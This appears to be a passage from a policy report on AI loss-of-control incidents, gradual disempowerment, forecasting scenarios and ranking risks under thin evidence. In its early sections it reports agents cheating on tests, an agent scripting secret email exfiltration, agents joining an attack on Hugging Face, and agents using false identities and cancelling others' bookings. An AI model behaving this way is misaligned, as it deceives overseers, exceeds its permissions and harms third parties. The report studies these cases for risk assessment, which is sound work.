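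METR can't say which, because it did not study how the behaviour arose in training. It also had six days on OpenAI's premises, relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and could not query the main model involved. It is plausible that training produced the goal, but the investigation does not establish this. To help find out, researchers could give the same model solvable and impossible exercises in a sealed copy of the environment and compare how often it cheats on each. If it cheats only on the impossible ones, removing broken exercises would help a lot. If it cheats on both, the cause is more likely to be what it learned.

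A later case shows that even the developer can be unsure why an AI misbehaves. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, in which case a safety measure against one danger would have contributed to another.

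The two readings are compatible because, in the port example, halving the 0.3 through better training lowers the product as much as halving the 0.2 through better security. They diverge as models improve, because a more capable agent may find openings that today's defenders miss, which would raise the 0.2 even if nobody relaxed security. The panel leaves open whether present safeguards will work against agents that can understand them and plan around them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* expresses cautious optimism that control can keep pace if companies invest in it. The Hugging Face attack can't settle this disagreement, which is about agents that nobody has built yet.

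### What an incident count can and can't tell

More cases should help, and several had appeared by autumn 2026. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

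The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. In terms of the three conditions, they had supplied part of the environment themselves. The result of ten in 122, about 8%, is therefore not a failure rate for the agents that customers use.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one case. Of 533 agents that were already active on the message board, over 90% quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face. Recording 700 separate failures would overstate the evidence, because the agents ran on similar models, had similar tasks and read the same messages. But recording only one failure would leave out how few agents held back. A register could avoid both errors by listing the event once, with the number of agents that took part and the number that could have but didn't.

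The number of reported incidents also depends on who chooses to publish them. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour while announcing a new system for disclosing them. A rise in the count that month reflects OpenAI's openness as much as its agents' behaviour. In Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, adds that companies benefit from making their systems sound powerful, which is another reason for suspicion. He considers such incidents a familiar alignment problem and doubts that they amount to rogue AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees, pointing to the growing number of cases.

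Common definitions would at least make the numbers comparable. On 16 October three American agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as a significant action that a highly capable agent takes without direction from an operator or an adversary, and that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight. A control incident is an event, whereas the UN panel uses "loss of control" for a condition that may last. An agent in Australia reportedly cancelled a stranger's gym booking to make room for its user. An agent that does this could breach its limits and still obey the next command to stop. Whether such a case is "significant" enough to count is a matter of judgement.

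The most useful measure may be the time between an agent's first breach and its operator noticing it, which no incident count includes. In the Hugging Face case, eight days passed between the start of the main attack and OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity. Companies could measure this interval in drills, without waiting for accidents.

### When every agent obeys

People might also lose control of AI even if every stop command works. Suppose all the banks in a country let AI agents decide on loans. Each agent does what its bank wants, and each bank can switch its agent off. But a bank that went back to human loan officers would take a week to make decisions that its competitors make in a second. It would lose its customers, so every bank has a strong reason to leave its agent on.

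Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could lose influence in this way. Their scenario requires no sudden leap in ability and no AI system that plots against its owners, so an assessor who looked only for the UN panel's three conditions would miss it. Unlike a coup carried out with AI's help, it doesn't require human plotters either.

According to this argument, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's labour and thinking, so they tend to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI takes over the work, the dependence weakens, and people also lose some of their ability to steer, since a strike has little force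 when employers don't need the strikers.

Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American national income has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of national income. People therefore account for most of the economy's supply and demand. Competition would push firms to replace workers with AI. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay social security contributions and minimum wages for people, but have few comparable costs for AI.

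Expectations can speed this up. A law firm that thinks AI will do its research in five years may stop training junior lawyers today. In five years it will have no experienced researchers, and it will have to use AI even if the AI is worse than the lawyers it could have trained.

In the milder form of this outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but direct a smaller share of the economy. If output grew from 100 to 1,000 and the part that people direct grew from 90 to 180, people would be twice as rich, but the share they direct would fall from 90% to 18%. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the prosperity may mask this loss. In the harsher form, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. If demand from AI-run firms raised the prices of land and energy fivefold, a doubled income would buy only two fifths as much of either as before.

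Culture would depend less on people as AI systems produced more of the art, news and even companionship. The state would depend less on its citizens, as in the intelligence curse, and AI would give it new ways to influence what they think.

The three systems also affect each other. Suppose haulage companies replace their drivers with driverless lorries. The drivers lose their wages, and their union loses its power to stop deliveries. The companies spend part of the savings on lobbying and advertising that present automated haulage as safer and greener. Public sympathy for the drivers fades, parliament cuts the tax on driverless lorries, and more companies switch. Each step makes the next easier, although nobody planned the sequence.

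### Decisive and accumulative risk

Gradual disempowerment belongs to a wider class of dangers that assessors could easily leave out. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A decisive risk would do so in a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. An accumulative risk would do so through smaller harms that are not existential on their own but add up until they pass a critical threshold. Kasirzadeh points out that people usually call these smaller harms ethical or social risks, so the distinction connects two fields of research that rarely cite each other.

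The harms in her main scenario include manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, lost trust, economic instability and violations of rights. A country could probably survive any one of them, but in combination they could let an attack no bigger than those it has already survived trigger a crisis. Suppose voters distrust the news because of forged recordings, many people have lost their jobs, and criminals then attack the computers that count an election. In a calmer year the courts would order a recount, but now the losers refuse to accept any result.

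*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats gradual loss of control as unintentional, as involving many AI systems, and as non-linear, so the final damage may be out of proportion to the last cause. It also maps one pathway, in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can't afford what they need. It concludes that much of the remedy has to come downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Retraining a model would do little in this pathway, because the model is already working properly.

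Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, so an assessor would look for institutions that recover more slowly from each shock. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, by contrast, institutions might run better than ever by ordinary standards while people lose their say in them.

### Would people notice and resist?

Technology has usually made people better off, which seems to count against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into more complex work. They think AI may compete with people across nearly all mental work, including the jobs they would move to. This reply is sound if AI becomes that general. But they also cite labour's steady 60% share as evidence that the economy depends on people, and that steadiness shows the dependence survived a century of automation. This is some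 reason to wait for the share to change before concluding that AI will affect people differently from earlier technology.

Another objection is that people would still own property. Shareholders and pension funds could own the AI companies, with a legal right to the profits. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep considerable wealth, but think that decisions would pass to AI systems that work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether votes and property rights keep their force when the economy no longer needs the people who hold them. This has not been tested. Even pensioners, who vote but mostly don't work, live in states that still depend on other people's work.

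Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both gradual accounts for leaving out resistance. He argues that they treat technology as following its own logic and society as merely absorbing the effects. Both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, inventions have never spread like that, because people interpret them, organise for or against them, and change their course.

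Jedlička compares the situation to a run on a bank. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may act long before it could. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, a sudden social upheaval caused by the expected arrival of advanced AI. In the haulage example, drivers in every other industry would then see what is coming, block the roads, and bring down the government before a tenth of the lorries are driverless.

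Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the simpler form of this objection, that people would notice and coordinate. They answer that people would try to defend their economic position through politics and culture, but companies would use their growing wealth to influence both. They also propose ways to slow the process, which implies that they don't consider it inevitable. But they assume, without demonstrating it, that the companies' influence would grow faster than the opposition. Jedlička's criticism is a reason to think a smooth, gradual loss of control is less likely. The major conflict he expects would still be dangerous, partly because a country in turmoil may hand more power to whoever promises order.

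Events in 2026 give him some support. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes the public reaction to the rogue agents as fierce even though the harm was relatively small, and the Indian Express reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all called for slower development. However, the reaction to the attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence that people would respond to a slow decline, such as a fall of half a percentage point a year in labour's share of income. The attack had a date, a victim and thousands of pages of transcripts, all of which such a decline lacks.

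### Measuring a slow loss

Kulveit and colleagues call for attempts to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. Without such estimates their theory is hard to refute, because falling wages could count as confirmation and rising wages as prosperity that masks the problem. One possible test is labour's share of income, which should fall as AI takes over mental work. If AI did half of that work and the share stayed at 60%, the result would count against their account of the economy. Indicators for culture and the state are harder to find, and any of these measures can mislead.

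| System | A possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of national income | It can also fall because large firms gain market power |
| Culture | The share of what people read and watch that no person wrote or selected | People may prefer it and be able to go back whenever they like |
| State | How often officials overrule an AI system's decision | Few reversals may mean good decisions or inattentive officials |

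In all three, it is hard to tell willing delegation from lost influence. A woman who lets an agent book her train tickets has given up nothing important if she can book the next one herself. The difference depends on whether people could take a task back and how hard that would be.

Officials can test whether staff are still able to work without AI. A city could run its benefits office without AI for one week a year and record how many claims its staff settle. If they settle 90% of the usual number in the first year and 40% in the fifth, they have lost ability in a way that would not appear in the city's budget or in a survey of satisfied claimants. The drill would cost money, delay some payments and be practical for only one office at a time. It couldn't show whether a whole country could do without AI at once, because every office, bank and supplier would then be looking for the same experienced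 staff.

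## Scenarios for where AI is heading

Whether AI takes people's jobs or escapes human control depends partly on future developments, which nobody can test for. Governments that must plan anyway use scenarios, a method older than AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, drew on work by the oil company Shell, the research organisation RAND and the UN's climate panel when it wrote its AI scenarios.

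To build a set of scenarios, a team chooses the few most important uncertainties and gives each a few possible states. It then discards the combinations that make no sense and writes a story for some of the rest. Other forecasters assign probabilities to futures already described, or write a single story with dates.

| Format | Example | What events can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
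| A set of scenarios without odds | The British government's and the OECD's scenarios for 2030 | Whether reality has left the range that the set covers | Whether any one scenario was likely |
| Probabilities for described futures | The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Whether things given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time | Whether a single probability was right |
| One story with dates | *AI 2027* | Which dated claims came true, and how late | Whether the ending is right, until its date arrives |

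### From 32 combinations to five

The British government relied heavily on judgement to build its first set of scenarios, described in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The office consulted over 70 experts in a hurry in 2023, because the government wanted the results for its AI Safety Summit that November. The team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. It then gave each of the five two extreme states for 2030, which made 32 possible combinations. For capability, the extremes were AI that only responds to requests and AI that sets its own goals.

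The team then compared every state with every other and eliminated pairs that seemed implausible. Ruling out heavy use of weak AI, for example, would have removed eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they thought made the most diverse and informative set. They did not vote on likelihood, so the final five are not necessarily the most probable.

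To write the stories, the team replaced the two extremes with scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Use | Open access | Safety | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

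None of the five scenarios scores above 3 for cooperation. The office left out mostly favourable futures and any new British policy so that officials could test their own policies on the problems in each scenario. That is sensible for a policy exercise, but anyone who treated the five as a sample of what might happen would be too pessimistic.

### What three years did to the set

Nobody can say before 2030 which of these scenarios came closest, but parts of them were out of date by June 2026, when the office published an update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The lower extreme for capability had assumed AI limited to "call and response" under human oversight, and AI agents had moved well beyond that. The office changed the name of the "AI Disappoints" scenario to "Slow Burn" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even the lowest capability score in the update represents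 systems substantially better than those of 2026.

The update also separates job losses from AI use, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. This is an improvement, because a hospital can use AI everywhere without dismissing anyone. All five scenarios are new, although four develop themes from the 2023 set. The office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance the set with a more hopeful future.

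In the revision, the office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI, a scenario that combined the highest capability with little use, into one called Take-Off, in which use is high. Every scenario in the update with a capability score of 3 or more now scores at least 4 for adoption. The set therefore has no case of capable AI that spreads slowly, roughly the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The office lists this combination among the set's limitations as a real possibility, but officials who rehearse only the five scenarios will not prepare for it.

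The Department of Health and Social Care narrowed the set further, adapting three of the five scenarios to test its plans and assuming that AI would be highly capable. It left out Slow Burn, in which public opposition deters some uses of AI in health care. That scenario is the most important one for testing a plan that relies on software to shorten waiting lists.

### The OECD's range of speeds

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the OECD, from stalled progress to acceleration. The OECD says the scenarios draw on experts' views and a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, and that the work informed the 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues. Hobbs also advised on the British update, so the two sets of scenarios are not fully independent.

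The sets of scenarios differ most in how slow they allow progress to be. Even in the slowest British scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. A plan could therefore work in all five British scenarios and still fail if progress stalled, a possibility the OECD's set allows for.

The British update explains what might produce each speed, and its evidence is stronger for some speeds than for others.

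| Speed | What would cause it | Evidence in the British update |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Shortages of computing power or specialised data, limits of current designs, or a conflict that disrupts supplies | Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips |
| Continuation | Larger systems, more efficient algorithms and better supporting software | METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to 12 hours in two years |
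| Take-off | AI systems automate AI research and so speed up their own improvement | Early signs that AI can complete some coding tasks that take people weeks |

The evidence for continuation is a measured trend. The evidence for a slowdown is a weakness that may never matter, and the evidence for take-off is an early sign of one ability it would require.

The British office treats likelihoods as outside its scope. On the OECD's scenarios, Pathak (2026) reports in *Growth trajectory of AI is highly uncertain through 2030* that the experts had little confidence in their ability to predict. Planners should therefore not assume that the middle scenarios are the most likely just because they are in the middle.

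### Fast progress under different owners

A scenario that specifies only the speed of progress leaves most social outcomes open. Two of the 2023 scenarios have the highest capability score but opposite scores for access. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, anyone can download the strongest models, and serious harm comes from a mix of misuse and accidents. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a few companies control the strongest models, and the economy quickly comes to depend on systems that may be too general to test fully. Police in the first scenario would have to watch thousands of possible culprits, while a regulator in the second would have to confront a company that the country can't do without.

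The 2026 update has a similar pair of scenarios with middling capability scores, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, several American companies lead, open models have partly caught up, and Britain has rising real wages and stable unemployment. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, unemployment reaches recession levels, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and most profits go abroad.

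This pair shows that equal capability can lead to very different societies. It does not show that ownership makes the difference, because the two futures also have opposite scores for cooperation and differ in how firms use AI. In an invented case that isolates ownership better, a British call centre replaces 1,000 people, who cost it £30 million a year, with an AI system. If only two foreign companies sell such systems, they might charge £20 million a year. If a dozen compete and a free model is nearly as good, the price might fall to £5 million, leaving the call centre and its customers with another £15 million a year. In both cases the system answers the same calls and the 1,000 people lose their jobs, so wider ownership of AI would not protect them without other measures.

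### Odds on a described future

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has a panel of experts who assign probabilities to described scenarios. These probabilities help with budgeting, since a finance ministry can reasonably spend more on preparing for a scenario with a 30% chance than for one with a 3% chance. Outsiders can also use them to score the experts' accuracy.

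Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel gives slow progress a 25% chance, moderate progress 50% and fast progress 25%. The Brier score, a common scoring method, adds up the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the future that happened and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. If progress turns out moderate, the panel scores 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25², or 0.375. Someone who knew nothing and gave each future a one-third chance would score 0.667. If progress turns out fast, the panel scores 0.875, which is worse than the uninformed guess. That single result would not discredit the panel, because events with a 25% chance should happen one time in four, and scores become informative only over many questions.

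It is also hard to judge whether a described scenario has come true. If the "fast" scenario includes new cancer cures and robots in most factories, and only the cures arrive, somebody has to decide whether that scenario happened. Short questions with dates and numbers avoid this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that used such questions. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn about half of what they did. One vague question about whether progress would be fast could not have shown that the same people were too optimistic about the test and too cautious about sales.

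### A story that its authors grade

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a single detailed narrative in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. AI takes over OpenBrain's coding in 2027 and reaches superintelligence within the year.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with what has happened since. The method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and how fast, and then adjust the forecast. A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published. The scenario had the leading companies worth $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took six months, until October, to reach that value. By this measure, events moved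 at about a third of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months, among American companies |

The February 2026 assessment put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, though this figure depends on the averaging method. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the assessment averaged by category instead, which is defensible. METR's time horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of the underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph originally shown to readers, which contained an error.

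The latest grading, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), estimates that reality is moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's pace. At that rate, an event that the story places 20 months after publication would arrive after 22 to 29 months, between about February and September 2027. The rise from 65% does not clearly show that reality is catching up, because the update dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, and the dropped SWE-bench prediction had been far off.

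Some of AI 2027's errors can't be described as progress being faster or slower than predicted. In the scenario, China's government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, has by then protected itself against major criminal hackers. The forecasters would not say the same of OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because neither is yet secure against its own agents. By their measure, their biggest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI, though they wonder whether they chose a poor survey question.

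Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors now also forecast without a narrative scenario. They estimate how many times as fast AI makes a company's programmers, subtract one, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that AI makes programmers 2 times as fast today, that the remainder doubles every 5 months, and that the speed-up will reach 20 when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, these take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

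The top of the range METR measured was a speed-up of 1.2, though METR thinks its study's results were too low. If that were today's speed-up, the remainder would start at 0.2 and the date would move to about May 2029. Kokotajlo finds it striking that this method and two others give him nearly the same answer. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

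In August the authors also made explicit that their forecasts assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible. This makes the forecasts harder to refute. The heads of several AI companies have called for slower development, and if they do slow down, a missed date could mean either that the forecast was wrong or only that development was slower than it assumed.

### Does detail mislead?

Critics say that vivid narratives seem more probable to readers than they are, an effect well known in psychology. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two countries to break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though two events together can't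 be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the story more convincing.

*AI 2027* describes dozens of events, so the whole story can be unlikely even if each event is likely. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In *AI 2027*, AI that codes better than any human arrives in March 2027, but Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, had a median estimate of 2030 when it was published.

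Defenders answer that errors are easier to find in precise forecasts. *Introducing AI 2027* points to Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, which got much right about the following years. Its mistakes are easy to find because he gave dates. For example, he expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. Outsiders can check such claims without the author's help, and by July 2025 a post called *Agents lag behind AI 2027’s schedule* had already done so for AI 2027.

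When a forecast states its assumptions as numbers, critics can find and correct its mistakes, which they can't do with a vague warning that AI might arrive soon. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing power were close, but she assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, while the review puts the figure at 200%.

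The criticism and the reply are both right. Detail can mislead people when they first read a story, but it also helps them correct their beliefs later if they come back to check. Many readers won't come back, but they could protect themselves by asking for a probability alongside the story.

Precision also helps less with the most important claims. Another commenter notes that the authors can grade predictions about revenue and test scores, but not whether a model shares its developers' goals, at least until something goes wrong. A scenario can therefore be accurate on such measures for two years and still be wrong about the outcome. Some of the successful predictions were also easy. The authors acknowledge this about a passage on how companies train their models, which was already true when they published it.

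## Ranking risks when the evidence is thin

An official who has read a scenario of what might happen still has to decide which danger to fund first. That decision comes late in the standard sequence of risk management, which Ziosi and colleagues set out. An organisation first writes down how much risk it will accept. It then identifies risks, analyses the likelihood and severity of each, compares the results with its limit, and reduces any risk that exceeds it. The order matters because an organisation that sets its limit after seeing the results can always set it just above them.

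For AI, the sequence tends to break down at the analysis stage. Jackson and colleagues find that research on catastrophic AI risks offers few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or systematically comparing their importance, so officials can't easily use it to set priorities.

### Two dangers and one doubtful number

A tenfold uncertainty about the probability of one risk can reverse a ranking. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals use AI to commit 10,000 frauds a year at an average cost of $100,000, or $1 billion in total, and that an AI-enabled disaster would cost $500 billion. If the chance of the disaster is 1% a year, its expected loss is $5 billion a year, and it should rank above the frauds. If the chance is 0.1%, its expected loss is $0.5 billion a year, and it should rank below them.

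Experience won't quickly show which estimate is right. Banks can count frauds every year, but a decade without a disaster is likely under either estimate, with a 90% chance if the higher one is right and a 99% chance if the lower one is.

The official can still rank the two risks. If she finds the two estimates equally plausible, the average chance is 0.55% and the expected loss is $2.75 billion, so the disaster comes first. When two estimates differ this much, the higher one largely determines the average, so the frauds come first only if she gives the higher estimate less than one chance in nine of being right.

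When risks are ranked by expected loss, anyone can move a danger up the list by imagining a larger loss. A catastrophe costing $500 trillion needs only a one-in-100,000 chance each year to produce the same expected loss as a $500 billion disaster with a 1% annual chance. Nobody can tell from experience whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. Expected loss is a good way to compare kinds of fraud, but it becomes unreliable when the result depends on a guess about a very small probability.

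Assessors can at least make the guess explicit. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework that adapts the nuclear industry's methods to AI. It produces bands of risk instead of single probabilities and records the assumptions behind them. In the example, the ranking changes at a probability of 0.2%. A band from 0.1% to 1% includes that value, which shows that the ranking is unsettled.

### Why waiting may not help

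The official could wait for better evidence, but she would then face the evidence dilemma. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that evidence lags behind AI development, so it may arrive too late to use. The Safety Report puts more weight on the risk of acting too early, which may entrench measures that don't work, though it also recognises that waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

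The dilemma is much milder for the frauds than for the disaster. Waiting a year costs up to $1 billion in further fraud, but investigators learn from 10,000 cases how the criminals work and which defences stop them. The government would learn little about the disaster by waiting a year, unless the disaster happened. Laboratory trials and capability tests can provide some evidence in advance, so paying for them is often better than just waiting.

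A panel's own rules can add to the delay. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the UN panel's co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel was deliberately cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. This protects the report against charges of alarmism, but a warning that members disagree about may have to wait for a later edition, even if a government would want to hear it now. Ressa said that the world "can no longer say we did not know". That is fair for the findings in the report, but governments may still not know about dangers the scientists could not agree on.

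### Words for uncertainty

Anyone who ranks risks from a report needs to know how sure its authors are. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus. The verbs in its executive summary often indicate how strong a claim is. The panel states as fact that AI-generated sexual abuse material now circulates more often. It writes that flattering chatbots have been "linked to" severe mental health incidents, including deaths, and that the gap between what AI can do and how well its risks are managed "may lead to" catastrophic outcomes.

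Readers can rank these claims by certainty, but "may" could mean a chance of 0.1%, 1% or 40%. The UN's climate panel attaches numbers to such words, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. AI assessors could use this scale for many of their findings, but it would not solve the official's problem, because its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", runs from 0 to 1% and so includes both estimates of the disaster.

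An assessment can also convey uncertainty by describing how experts disagree, as the 2025 edition of the Safety Report did for loss of control. Some experts considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. This is more informative than a compromise statement they could all accept. But the official would also want to know how many experts hold each view and why, since her ranking depends on whether she should give the higher estimate more than a one-in-nine chance of being correct.

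### Matching the response to the danger

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe the evidence and severity for each of their five areas of impact, largely without estimating probabilities. They draw on safety tests of models for evidence of dangerous abilities, on incident records for past harm, and on the judgement of experts and institutions for slow or extreme risks.

| Area | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
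| Misuse and crime | Many incidents and rapid growth, with strong evidence of fraud and cyberattacks | Substantial harm, with incident numbers still rising |
| Information integrity | False and synthetic content keeps spreading, and detection is unreliable | Substantial harm that reaches more people |
| Critical systems | More high-risk uses, with rising risks of failure and overreliance | Increasing harm, with potentially significant effects |
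| Social cognition and structure | Effects on jobs, education and thinking are still emerging | Limited harm now, but it accumulates |
| Catastrophic and existential risks | Mainly capability tests and expert opinion | Some harm is emerging, and the potential consequences are severe |

The two columns overlap more than their headings suggest. The evidence entry for critical systems describes how the danger is growing rather than how strong the evidence is. The severity entry for misuse refers to the number of incidents, which is a measure of frequency. A column that distinguished randomised trials from incident reports and opinion would have better helped readers decide how far to trust each row.

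In a more original step, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh then judge particular situations by urgency and potential consequences, because two situations in the same area may need different treatment. A situation is more urgent if harm is frequent, spreads fast or leaves little time to intervene. Its potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

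| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Rapid response | Platforms and institutions share reports, warn people and help victims |
| Lower | Widespread and gradual | Long-term monitoring | Officials track the effects on different groups and adjust training or teaching |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | Developers test for dangerous abilities, restrict or postpone release, and keep a means of human takeover |
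| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Routine management | Organisations check quality, listen to users and review the system periodically |

The 10,000 frauds need a rapid response, and the $500 billion disaster needs safeguards before deployment. Different people do these jobs, so a government can start both without deciding whether the chance of the disaster is 1% or 0.1%, as ranking them in a single list would require.

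However, it is still uncertain where to place a danger that has never occurred. An analyst who expects years of warning before an AI-assisted pandemic could judge it less urgent and recommend monitoring, while a colleague who expects no warning would want safeguards before deployment. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe these judgements as qualitative and set no numerical limits, so the method can't settle the dispute. It also doesn't show how a government with $1 billion should divide the money between fraud investigators and model testers.

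They do recommend regular reassessment, which makes a wrong placement less harmful. For example, a note-taking program under routine management should be reassessed if many clinics adopt it at once or similar errors start to cluster.

### What incident counts can contribute

Incident records seem more reliable than judgements about urgency. The AI Index's incident count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, and the OECD monitor's rose by about 70%.

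The number of recorded incidents is the number that happen multiplied by the share that is reported. The AI Index's totals rose from 233 to 362. If 1,000 incidents happened in each year, a rise in the reported share from 23.3% to 36.2% would produce those totals without any increase in harm. Harm may also grow faster than the count once chatbot fraud is too common to make the news.

Researchers could estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two registers, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by netting it twice. Suppose one register holds 200 frauds, another holds 300, and 60 appear in both. The second register then contains 30% of the frauds in the first. If it also contains 30% of all frauds, its 300 entries imply a total of about 1,000. This works only if cases enter the two registers independently. If both registers rely on news stories, they will tend to include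 the same prominent cases, and the estimate will be too low.

Even a complete count of incidents would be a poor basis for ranking risks, because a $100,000 fraud and a $500 billion disaster would each add one to the total. Counts are more useful for following one well-defined harm over time, provided the reporting rules stay the same. But fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. If a country makes reporting compulsory, its total will probably rise sharply, and it may look more dangerous than a neighbour that doesn't require reports.

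### Asking experts to rank

Assessors often ask experts about dangers that have no historical record. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 respondents from business, government, universities and civil society rated the likely severity of a list of global risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, while misinformation and disinformation ranked second and fourth.

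The respondents evidently expect AI's worst effects to come later. But few of them are likely to specialise in AI, and they rate severity without giving a separate probability, so someone who thinks a disaster would be terrible but very unlikely could reasonably give it a high score or a low one. AI's rank also depends on how the organisers divide the list, because AI contributes to misinformation and cyberattacks, which have their own entries. A list of only AI risks, like the 24 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reduces that problem, but a finance minister can't use it to decide whether to worry more about AI or floods.

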